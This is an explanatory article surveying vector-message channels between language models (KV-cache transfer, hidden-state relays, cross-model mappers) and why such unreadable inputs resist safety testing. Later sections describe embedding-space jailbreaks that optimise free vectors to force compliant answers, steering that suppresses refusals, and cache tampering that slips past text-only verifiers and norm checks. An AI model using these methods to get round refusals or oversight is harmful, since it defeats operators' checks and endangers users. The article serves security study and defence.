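# Security of vector messages between AI models: why inputs with no readable form are hard to test

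## How models exchange vectors instead of text

A vector message is a set of numbers that software copies from one AI model into another, or into another run of the same model, in place of text. In most systems that combine several language models, one model still writes a message, such as a plan or a summary, and the next one reads it. In the past few years, researchers have built systems that instead pass on numbers from the model's internal computation. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen such methods from the period up to July 2026. Developers want vector messages because they save computation and may lose less information than a summary. But people can't read them, and the usual ways of testing and filtering a language model's input assume readable text.

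### How a transformer reads and answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so at this stage the word "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

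The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) used in many of the experiments below, has 36 layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, called the position's hidden state at that layer. Hidden states incorporate more context from layer to layer, so the two senses of "bank" end up with different vectors.

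Context enters through attention. At each layer the model computes three vectors from a position's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all positions so far, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. For position *t*:

output(*t*) = Σ a(*t*,*i*) · v(*i*), where a(*t*,*i*) is proportional to exp( q(*t*)·k(*i*) / √*d* )

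The sum runs over all positions *i* up to *t*, and *d* is the length of a key. A layer runs this computation several times in parallel, in units called heads.

All the model needs from earlier positions to process a new token is their keys and values. Serving software keeps these in memory as the KV cache and splits the work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the cache and adding each new token's keys and values to it. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) points out that during decode the model has access to the prompt only through the cache. Anyone who replaces the cache therefore changes what the model answers from, even if the written prompt on file stays the same.

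Prefill takes longer with longer prompts and larger models. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026), Heo, Shafipour and colleagues at NVIDIA found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 1.2 seconds to read 8,000 tokens and about 7 seconds to read 32,000. A system that switches between models has to repeat prefill at every switch.

### What one model can send to another

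The simplest vector message is a mixed embedding. To write a token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and discards the rest of the distribution. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CIPHER, a 2024 method by Pham and colleagues that instead sends an average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the model's output probabilities. If the model gives 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no", the message is 0.6 times the embedding of "yes" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "no". The resulting vector need not match any token's embedding. The two models must share an embedding table. Liu rates embeddings as the least informative kind of message because they leave out the source model's intermediate computation.

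Hidden states include that computation. Interlat, a 2026 method by Du and colleagues, passes a whole sequence of the source model's last-layer hidden states to the target model, after aligning them with the target's own. An earlier method by Ramesh and Li takes only the hidden state of the source's final token and inserts it at the corresponding position in the target. The source and target need similar internal designs for this to work.

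LatentMAS, by Zou and colleagues, sends the entire KV cache. All its agents run the same model, and a typical chain has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each agent before the solver reads its instructions and the question, then takes a number of "latent steps", in which the software feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input without converting it into a token. The next agent receives the full cache and places it in front of its own, layer by layer. Only the solver writes text. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) note in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* that the cache positions from latent steps have no corresponding tokens. A log of the text that went into such a chain would therefore miss these positions.

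Full caches are also large. For Qwen3-8B, each token takes up 144 KiB, and every position an agent sends uses space in the target's context window. When Rossi and colleagues had three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens and send their full caches, the target had too little space left to write an answer on any task. Newer methods therefore send less. KVComm sends only some layers. Zhang and colleagues send a single layer, which cuts the volume by a factor of 28 to 36. CacheBack, the method of Rossi and colleagues, keeps only the positions that receive the most attention from the target's question. Most of these positions correspond to ordinary tokens in the source document. The software could send them as token IDs, so much of a CacheBack message could stay readable.

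### Converting a cache for a different model

A KV cache normally fits only the model that computed it. Two models may differ in their number of layers or the length of their keys, and even caches with the same shape contain different numbers. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, explains that the keys and values at each layer depend on the layers below, so differences between two models compound with depth. The paper proposes giving each model one adapter that translates its cache into a shared space and another that translates out of it. Adding a model therefore requires only two new adapters, however many models it exchanges caches with. The tests used small models, with 100 to 400 million parameters.

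Most other work uses a mapper, a trained or fitted function that converts the cache of one particular source model for use by one particular target model. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), by Fu, Min and colleagues, trains a neural network that projects the source's cache and merges it with the target's. A learned gate selects the target layers where the merging happens. The target still processes the text and computes its own cache, which the source's cache supplements. Later mappers are designed to let the target skip processing the text.

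Heo and colleagues' mapper does this with linear regression. They ran the source and target models, for example the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, on the same 500 passages of educational web text, each 1,024 tokens long. Models in the same family split text into the same tokens, so each token's keys and values in the source's cache can be paired with those in the target's. The regression predicts the target's keys and values from the source's.

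The procedure begins with a search, for each layer of the target, for the source layers that predict it best; most pairs used between 8 and 20. The next step deals with position. These models mark where a token stands by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position. The software undoes the source's rotation before the fit and applies the target's rotation afterwards, so that the regression concerns content alone. Then, for every head of every target layer, one formula gives a matrix for the keys and another for the values:

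W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X holds the source's vectors for one token, and the same row of Y holds the target's vector for that token. The small constant λ, here 0.01, keeps the solution stable and makes this a ridge regression, which gives the "ridge mapper" its name. Each fit uses about 128,000 tokens, and the whole job takes 47 to 87 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs. The matrices then turn the source's cache into an estimate of the cache that the target would have computed, and the target uses this estimate to answer.

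The formula minimises squared distance on ordinary web text. The fit does not account for whether the target model still refuses harmful requests or still ignores instructions in web pages.

Accuracy after the transfer varied widely. The target kept 97.6% of its own accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, in the transfer from Qwen3 14B to 32B. It kept 72.8% from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, but only 18.2% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Two pairs of Ministral models kept between 42% and 44%. The closeness of the regression's fit was a poor predictor of retained accuracy. Over twelve transfers, retained accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark had a correlation of −0.20 with the share of variance that the regression explained in the keys, and +0.57 with the similarity of the attention outputs. A target uses its cache only through attention, so a small error in the parts its queries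 weight heavily can reduce accuracy more than a large error elsewhere.

Heo and colleagues blamed such misplaced errors for the Ministral failures, and replacing the regression with a small neural network raised HellaSwag retention on the worst pair from 58.7% to 95.5%. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute the original collapse to position handling instead. They refitted the plain ridge mapper on the same pair, re-applied the target's rotation to the keys, and got 68.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 72.2% for the target alone. If they are right, the collapse may reflect an implementation problem more than a limit of linear mappers.

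*CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the regression but makes it narrower. Each target head draws on one source head per selected layer, instead of all of them as in the ridge mapper, and the mapper for Qwen3 14B to 32B shrinks from 4,096 to 512 MiB. A second fit, on 24 documents with four questions each, then adjusts the value matrices so that the attention outputs match those the target model produces when it processes the text itself.

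SwaT, the mapper in *Swarm Telepathy*, connects models from different families, which split the same text into different tokens. It is a small transformer that attends to the source's cache, aligns the two sets of tokens by their character positions, and produces keys and values for the target. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained it to reproduce the target's own cache and to make the target predict the correct continuation, keeping both models frozen. Each mapper needed fewer than 50 million tokens and less than one GPU-day. The target's layers never process the original text, but SwaT needs that text, in the target's tokens, as one of its inputs. After training on English text alone, SwaT also passed visual information from a vision-capable source to a text-only target.

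| Mapper | Model pairs | Does the target read the text itself? | Quality that its developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cache-to-Cache* | Different sizes and families | Yes | 8.5–10.5% higher average accuracy than single models |
| Ridge mapper, Heo and colleagues | Same family | No | 73–98% of the target's own accuracy on four pairs, 42–44% on two |
| CacheBridge, Qu and colleagues | Same family | No | On average 98% of the target's own score on chat and reasoning, 103% on tasks with retrieved documents |
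| SwaT, Alabdulkareem and colleagues | Different families | No, but the mapper receives the tokens | Averages from 92% to 143% of the target's own score, over ten pairs |

Values above 100% are possible because the source can process the input better than the target would. The 143% comes from an 8-billion-parameter source and a 3-billion-parameter target. Results were worse in an independent test by Baser and colleagues, who trained the ridge mapper, its neural-network variant, CacheBridge and SwaT on three model families. Every mapper lowered the target's MMLU score by 3.0 to 14.4 points, and the loss on GSM8K reached 46 points.

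### What developers gain

Text is slow because the source must write it token by token and the target must then read it. Rossi and colleagues timed three Qwen3-8B agents that each read articles and wrote a message about them, and the median time on a single GPU was 73.2 seconds. A written message also leaves out whatever the source did not put into words, including alternatives it considered. Vector messages are meant to be faster and preserve more information, and the papers that introduce them mostly report improvements. LatentMAS gained 2.8 to 4.6 points of accuracy over text and ran about four times as fast. *Cache-to-Cache* reports 3 to 5% higher accuracy than text, with half the delay. With its cache compressed to the length of a written summary, SwaT was on average 40% more accurate than the summary and four times as fast.

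The measured speed of the mappers depends on which steps are timed. Heo and colleagues compAre only the computation, and report that mapping the cache for a history of 8,000 tokens was 17 times as fast as a new prefill by the target. Qu and colleagues put the same kind of mapper into a full serving system, on the same pair of Qwen3 models, and found that the first word of the answer took 2.8 times as long as with a new prefill. Their figure also covers moving the cache between GPUs and installing it, and in one profiled run the machines spent about 69% of the time waiting for each other. CacheBridge reorganises this path and cuts the delay for a 32,000-token history to about a sixth of that of a new prefill, but this took engineering well beyond the mapper.

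Even when accuracy improves, the target may not be using what the source sent. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping caches. The target received the cache for its own question, the cache from a different question, a cache of zeros, or random numbers with the same statistics as the real cache. If the target uses the message's content, a cache from the wrong question should lower accuracy.

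In one set of tests, the target needed the source's message to answer. Only the source saw four invented pairings of nonsense words, and the target had to say which word went with which. With LatentMAS's relay on Qwen3-8B, the target answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the source had read pairings that did not contain the answer, accuracy fell to between 23% and 25%, about the level of guessing among four options. Results were similar on four other models, though Mistral-Nemo-12B scored somewhat lower, at 84 to 86%. When Qwen3-8B was given the cache from a different question, it gave the answer that matched that cache about 64% of the time, so the target uses the content of a relayed cache even when that content is misleading.

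On standard benchmarks of school mathematics, science and medical exam questions, however, which the target could answer alone, the wrong cache did about as well as the right one. For the Qwen3 models, the audit could bound the difference below 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had reported. On the medical questions, the target's score fell 14.7 points with a cache of zeros, but only 0.4 points with a cache from another patient's case. Much of the benefit there seems to come from having some well-formed cache.

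The audit also ran the nonsense-word test on two other systems. KVComm, with its selected layers, scored about 32% with the right cache and 23% with a wrong one. The released version of *Cache-to-Cache* scored 23% with either cache, so Cheng and colleagues found no sign that anything specific to the question got through, though they tested only one configuration. Zhang and colleagues' results also call for caution, since their single-layer method consistently beat LatentMAS's full cache but only roughly matched ordinary text. The case for vector messages is therefore strongest where one agent holds information that the other lacks, which is also where the target cannot independently check what it receives.

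### Where vector messages are in use

Moving a KV cache is routine when the same model computes it and answers from it. Hosted services keep the cache of a prompt's opening and reuse it when a later request begins the same way; W&B's *Prefix caching* describes this as automatic on supported models. Large operators also run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, so the cache crosses a network in the middle of every request. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this split as the standard design for serving at scale. In production, Cloudflare uses Moonshot AI's Mooncake software to share the cache of Moonshot's Kimi model across several GPUs, according to its *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*.

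Transfer between different models is still mostly confined to research. It requires access to the internals of both models, which is easy to get with open-weight models but usually impossible for an outside customer of a closed one. Baser and colleagues see the first signs of a market and cite a November 2026 post by OneTriangle Research as an example of cache conversion offered as a hosted service. Demand could grow if agents from different vendors are combined more often, and the same paper quotes a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that more than 60% of multi-agent systems will do this by 2028. A mapper would also be easy to add to existing infrastructure. Where prefill and decode already run on separate machines, it would let the prefill machines run a cheaper model.

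### Terms for attacks

Security research on these channels takes most of its terms from work on text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override the user's task. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. It needs a baseline, because safety-trained models answer some harmful requests without any attack. Baser and colleagues, who tested open-weight models in the laboratory, therefore compare the rate after one agent transfers its cache to the next (a handoff) with the rate when the target reads the same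 text itself.

An adversarial vector is one that an attacker has chosen or altered to change the receiving model's behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a component beforehand and that stays hidden until a trigger activates it. For instance, someone could plant a backdoor in a mapper through its calibration text.

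## What it takes to validate an input, and what a vector lacks

Validating an input means having grounds to believe that it will not make the system misbehave. Misbehaviour includes answering a harmful request, following an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page, and giving a wrong answer because someone altered a message in transit. The grounds may be that someone has read the input, that the system has handled many similar inputs well, or that the operator knows exactly how the input was produced. Even for text, these grounds never amount to proof, so the difference between validating text and validating vectors is one of degree.

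Under this definition, validation depends on the input, the system and what the system's operator knows. An odd paragraph that is harmless to a chatbot may be dangerous to an agent that can send email, so the agent's operator needs stronger evidence that it is safe before accepting it. The same file can count as validated for the operator who produced it but not for one who received it from a stranger. High benchmark accuracy is not enough to validate the file for either operator, because a mathematics benchmark does not test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

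### What checking text relies on

The usual ways of checking text rely on four conditions:

1. Someone can read the text and understand it.
2. The text consists of symbols from a finite vocabulary, from which testers can write test cases.
3. Testers know roughly what a normal input looks like.
4. The checker and the model receive the same thing.

A vector message weakens all of them, though not equally, and there are serious objections to each part of the argument.

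The simplest way to check a text input is to read it. A person who finds "forward this file to the address below" in a product review can see that it does not belong there. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) contrasts text, which outsiders can inspect, with KV caches, which mix an agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning and private information in a form that is hard to inspect. Unreadable messages could be a problem even without an attacker. A forum essay, *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, raises the concern that a harmful plan formed in one agent could pass unseen to the next and grow over many handoffs. The essay offers no experiment, and its author knows of no study of what happens to such messages over long chains.

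Hardly anyone reads most text prompts, because software filters screen them, but people still build and correct those filters. They label the training examples, settle disputed cases and read the messages that got through. With a vector, they have little to label except what the model does after receiving it. Tools can sometimes translate a vector exactly if it came from text, but the same procedure can return innocent-looking text for an altered vector, as the steering experiments described later illustrate.

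The finite vocabulary lets testers write tests based on what the inputs mean. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), models in that family read every text as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 151,669. A tester can write a harmful request, rephrase it, translate it and send it to a colleague to try on another model. A vector's components have no agreed meanings, and a vector made for one model is usually useless in another.

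Text filters and safety training fail too. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) lists jailbreaks that use role play, computer code, examples of harmful answers, ciphers and languages with little safety training data. So a finite vocabulary doesn't provide safety or anything close to full coverage, but it does make failures easier to learn from. A tester who finds that a cipher jailbreak works can describe the failure in words, write a hundred variants and check whether a fix covers them.

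Knowing what inputs normally look like also helps. A bank's chatbot mostly receives questions about accounts, so a page of random characters stands out. For vectors, developers can try to define what is normal by recording the typical size and spread of the numbers in honest messages. Checking against these statistics can catch crude tampering, but it may also flag honest messages. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies agents that each hold different evidence, and it points out that an honest agent may be an outlier because it saw something the others did not. The statistics also don't measure a message's effect. In the same experiments, an attacker got past a check on size by keeping the message's size within the normal range.

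With text, a filter in front of a model reads the same words as the model, so the fourth condition is normally met and easy to overlook. In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist agent sends a short visible statement along with a full KV cache. A verifier reads only the statements, while the coordinator that writes the answer also uses the caches. If someone changes a cache, the statement stays the same and the verifier can't detect the change. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of attacker, who can alter a handoff but not the prompts, the written messages, the model's weights or the final answer. The attacker needs access to the system's internals, for instance through compromised serving infrastructure, a debugging tool that exposes internal states, or a third-party component that handles the caches. Ordinary chat users don't have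 this access.

If the receiver has the original text, it can check a vector by recomputing it. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works. A model computes keys and values from its hidden states by fixed steps, including the rotation that marks a key's position. In tests on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the recomputed keys and values matched the stored ones bit for bit, except for keys in sliding-window layers, where the rotation needs extra information about position. The models also generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache.

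This is the strongest objection, and it largely succeeds where it applies. A receiver that has the text and the same model can compute the cache itself and ignore the one it was sent, but it then has to run the prefill that the handoff was supposed to save. The method also fails for latent steps, which have no corresponding text, and it cannot check a mapper's output exactly, because even an untampered estimate differs from the recomputed cache.

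Finally, the operator can still check what the system does. This reduces how much they need to know about the input, but doesn't tell them what the input means. Asif and colleagues note that safety mechanisms in multi-agent systems typically act on outputs or tool actions. A filter that recognises instructions for making a weapon works regardless of which channel prompted them. Output checks are weaker against wrong answers that look right. Wang and colleagues required the answers in their attacks to remain well formed, so the damage showed up only as lost accuracy. In a chain of agents that exchange vectors, the last agent may also be the only one that produces readable output.

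### How much a vector message can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 151,669 carries at most log₂(151,669) ≈ 17.2 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single it out. Its entry in the KV cache is far larger. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-4B gives 36 layers and 8 key-value heads, which 32 query heads share. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) adds that each key and each value has 128 numbers. One token therefore takes up

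2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. At 16 bits per number this makes 1,179,648 bits, about 68,500 times the 17.2 bits of the token itself. Brito and Baquero's system used about 279 MB of cache per question with this model, which corresponds to roughly 1,900 positions. Ordinary text of that length, stored as token numbers, would fit into about 4 kilobytes.

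These figures measure storage. A cache computed from text contains no more information than that text, because the text and the model's fixed weights determine every number in it. For ten tokens, the cache takes up almost 12 million bits, but there are only 151,669¹⁰ possible ten-token texts, so it conveys at most about 172 bits. The rest comes from computation that the receiver could repeat.

An attacker can choose any numbers, not just those found in honest caches. The best measurements of how many of those bits can then influence the receiving model cover a single input vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and used gradients to adjust one vector until the model predicted a chosen text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits, which in theory is enough for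 1,931 tokens. In practice, the model could predict texts of up to 512 tokens. The vector's usable content, measured by how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, was about 2,120 bits, or 6% of its storage.

The larger Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a novel from one vector, but only 792 tokens of random words. The novel's total is higher because the model can predict much of the text without the vector. Measured in bits, the two results are close, at about 4,900 for the novel and 4,500 for the random words. So one freely chosen vector can carry more than 250 times as much information as the token it replaces.

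*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) qualifies this result. Kuratov and colleagues had scored each prediction with the correct preceding words supplied. When the model instead continued from its own output, average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B at 1,568 tokens fell to 40%, because a mistake in the first few words causes errors in the rest. But by lengthening the text one token at a time, Tarasov and colleagues found vectors that reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly.

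These vectors did not work as summaries, however. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one before a task, accuracy on multiple-choice tests dropped even though the model could still read the original text, and performance on tests that required a written answer collapsed almost completely. They conclude that the vector steers the model towards a particular output and does not encode information the model can use flexibly. That is a severe limitation for passing on knowledge, but much less of one for an attacker who only wants to force a particular output. Finding such a vector required access to the model's weights and a separate optimisation for each text, and the results do not show how much of a full KV cache an attacker could use.

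### Which internal states text can produce

An internal state is text-reachable if the model can enter it by reading some sequence of tokens. Tests written as text can produce only text-reachable states, so they cannot show how the model behaves when a vector message puts it in any other state.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in standard transformers, two different texts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the final token. A function is "injective" if it never sends two inputs to the same output. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist but have probability zero if the weights start from random values and the model is then trained by gradient descent.

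The proof treats the distance between two texts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different hidden states. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and the proof also shows that a finite number of training steps does not move them into it. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

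The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no two with the same final state. They then took the ten texts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no match among more than 343 billion pairs per model. But coarse rounding can give different texts the same state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no matches among sampled texts at full precision or with 8-bit hidden states, but a few at 4 bits. A heavily compressed message may therefore not identify its text uniquely.

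Injectivity also makes it possible to recover the text. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a program can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keep it, and move on to the second. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, uses gradients to guide this search. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, ten tokens took about nine minutes. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

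Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a state produced by text comes from exactly one text, which is what "invertible" means in their paper's title. They did not prove that every state comes from a text. A Qwen3-4B cache with *T* positions can hold any of 2^(1,179,648*T*) bit patterns, but at most 151,669^*T* texts of that length exist, or about 2^(17*T*), so almost none of the possible caches can result from reading text.

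Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a related result for activation steering, a common technique that adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to suppress refusals. The steered states almost surely match no text. This holds for random steering vectors and for those that researchers usually compute by subtracting the average state for one set of prompts from the average for another. Even a vector built to match some text at one position almost surely fails to match it at the next.

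SipIt also failed on steered states from three small models. It stopped at the first token every time because no token in the vocabulary gave a matching state. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead mostly recovered the original prompt, sometimes with small errors. Given this recovered text, the model behaved normally and refused the harmful request, although it had complied in the steered state. A checker that tested only the nearest text would therefore have approved the steered state. A failed match is a warning sign of tampering only in a system whose legitimate messages all come directly from text, because latent steps and mappers also produce states that match no text.

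An input that no text can produce is not necessarily dangerous. A cache that differs from one computed from text only in the last digit of one number may match no text, but the model will probably treat the two alike. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered states can come to those of real prompts. Their theorem also treats the numbers as continuous, although the findings held in a test with weights rounded to 4 bits.

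Jiang and Haghtalab approached the matter from the other end and asked whether some input exists for every output. If someone can choose the input vectors freely, the answer is yes for most transformers in current use. The reason lies in how a layer computes its result. It normalises its input *x*, which limits its size, applies a function *f*, and adds the outcome back to *x*:

g(*x*) = *x* + f(norm(*x*))

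An input *x* produces the target *y* if *x* = *y* − f(norm(*x*)). The normalised input is limited in size, so f(norm(*x*)) is too, and the right-hand side always lies within some fixed ball around zero. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required *x*. The same reasoning applies to each layer of a stack in turn.

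As a demonstration, the two authors found input vectors that made GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. Safety training cannot remove such inputs, because it only changes the weights. However, the theorem covers only the final layer's output at all positions at once, and its authors say that it does not carry over directly to text prompts or to models that write one token after another. It also guarantees that the vectors exist but gives no estimate of how hard they are to find.

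### What a test suite covers

Testers cannot try every possible text, because Qwen3's vocabulary allows more than 10¹⁰³ sequences of 20 tokens. They instead test a sample and assume that a model treats similar texts similarly, so a refusal is some evidence that the model will also refuse paraphrases of that request. Jailbreaks show that this assumption sometimes fails, but testers can check it by writing paraphrases and testing them.

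A suite of text tests carries over to vector messages only when the source model reads the test texts and sends its usual messages. The results are then evidence about unaltered messages made in the same way. They provide little evidence about altered messages, because even a very large suite contains no text that can produce them. For example, Mishra and colleagues sent 572 harmful requests to several models, first without an attack, then with a simple text attack that forces the answer to begin in a compliant way, and then with steering.

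| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The model in the last row had been trained to withstand disturbances of its hidden states. It resisted the text attack completely but failed on nine out of ten requests under steering, so a tester who tried only the text attack would have given it a perfect score. The measure is rough because the study judged success by searching the answers for certain phrases, and other text attacks might have succeeded.

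Testers can also send random, steered or optimised vectors, which is a good way to find failures. But passing such a test is weaker evidence than it would be for text, because it is unclear which other vectors the result applies to. Tarasov and colleagues found that vectors that were equally good at making a model produce the same text could lie far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. A blocklist of known bad vectors, even one that covered their close neighbours, would probably miss many others with the same effect.

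### Three hard cases

Encoded text, such as a request in a cipher, can still be checked even though it is unreadable at first sight. A reader who sees only scrambled letters has no grounds for trusting the message, and the model may understand it. But the checker receives the same characters as the model and can see that they are abnormal, so the operator can simply reject the message. Anyone who decodes it can test the result by encoding it again and comparing it with the original. An altered vector would fail the equivalent test, as the steered states did, leaving the checker with no text to read.

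Testers who can't read a language can hire a speaker or use machine translation. Until they do, good results in English are weak grounds for trusting the model in that language, because it may have learned the language well from general text while its safety training barely covered it. A model can also act on vector messages that nobody has tested, but there are no speakers to hire for them. Images fall in between, because a person can look at a picture and still miss small changes that affect the model.

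The third case is a KV cache that someone honestly computed from a harmless recipe. No person can read it, but it may be one of the best-validated inputs in the system. If the receiver has the recipe and the same model, it can recompute the cache and confirm that the two match. The operator has about as good a reason to trust the cache if its own server produced it and nobody could have altered it since. In either case, the operator has exactly as much reason to trust the cache as to trust the recipe. If the same cache arrives from a stranger without its text, it is just as harmless, but the operator can't know that without recovering the text. Unreadability is therefore a problem mainly when the origin is also unknown, or when the model that answers is not the one that processed the text.

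### Existing testing guidance

Published security guidance for language models mostly addresses text. The 2025 top-ten list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, has an entry called "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", but it deals mainly with retrieval systems. These store documents as embeddings to search them, and the passages they find usually reach the model as text. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency, sorts attacks on generative models mainly by whether they come through the supply chain, the user's prompt or retrieved content. ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE, describes prompt injection and the poisoning of retrieval data.

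OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, from December 2025, includes insecure communication between agents, and authenticating messages makes sense whatever their format, including vectors. Authentication shows who sent a message and whether it changed on the way, but a compromised sender can authenticate a harmful message. There is less guidance on the content itself. Asif and colleagues (2026) found that earlier work on KV cache security dealt with isolating and deleting caches on servers, and they knew of no principled framework for controlling what a shared cache contains.

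Mishra and colleagues make the most directly relevant recommendation, though they were writing about steering. They advise evaluators to report separately how easily a model fails through its prompts and how easily it fails when someone changes its internal states. They worried that people would mistake the second figure for a risk to ordinary chat services, where users can only send text. A developer whose agents accept vectors from elsewhere needs both figures.

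## Adversarial vectors that correspond to no text

A user who can only type has to build an attack from tokens in the model's vocabulary. If a system also accepts vectors, an attacker can supply any vector where a token's embedding would go, including one that matches no token. Researchers call this an embedding-space attack. It needs far less computation than a comparable text attack, because the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

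### Searching without a vocabulary

Suppose an attacker wants to add 20 tokens to a harmful request so that the model answers it. With Qwen3's vocabulary, there are about 3 million ways to change one of the 20. The gradient shows which way to move an embedding, but there is almost never a token at the new position. The attacker's program therefore has to choose a real token, run the model to see whether the change helped, and try again. GCG, a text attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, changes one token at a time in this way.

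With free vectors, the program can change all 20 embeddings at once and keep whatever numbers result. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with a standard set of harmful requests. The model always began its answer as the attacker wanted, after 8.8 steps on average. The attack had no limit on the size of its changes, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually have to keep changes small so that the picture still looks normal. The resulting vectors did not correspond to words.

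A vector attack requires more access than a text attack. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients, and the system has to accept vectors as input. Text attacks also transfer more easily between models. Zou and colleagues optimised text on open models with 7 billion parameters and found that it also worked on much larger closed ones.

### The 2024 demonstration

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested the attack more fully. They left the request unchanged and placed one or more free vectors *v* after it, choosing *v* to minimise

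L( F(*e* ∥ *v*), *y* )

Here *e* stands for the embeddings of the request, ∥ means that *v* follows *e*, and F gives the model's predictions. The target *y* is the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a guide". L is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives *y* a higher probability. The attacker only has to optimise *v* for this opening, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

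In the individual version of the attack, the program finds a new *v* for each request. In the universal version, it minimises the average of L over many requests, which gives a single *v* that may also work on requests outside the training set.

The tests covered four open models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. Individual attacks had a cumulative success rate of at least 99.4% on all of them. Universal vectors trained on half of the requests reached nearly 100% on the other half.

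"Cumulative" means that a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The optimisation produces a new vector at every step, and the model answers each one. In one comparison on Llama-2, the success rate was 68.5% when Schwinn and colleagues counted only the first vector that triggered the target opening, and 100% when they counted every attempt. For universal attacks on Vicuna, the final vectors alone succeeded between 71% and 87% of the time, depending on how many vectors the attacker used.

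Which figure is more realistic depends on the attacker. Someone running the model on their own computer can read all the answers and keep the best one, so the cumulative rate is realistic for them. Someone who secretly inserts a vector into another party's system may get only one try, although they could practice on an identical copy first.

Repeated attempts also multiply measurement errors. The main test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense. The answers were probably not mostly nonsense, since a separate classifier rated them as significantly more toxic than normal answers on three of the four models. But the study did not check whether the harmful instructions in the answers were correct.

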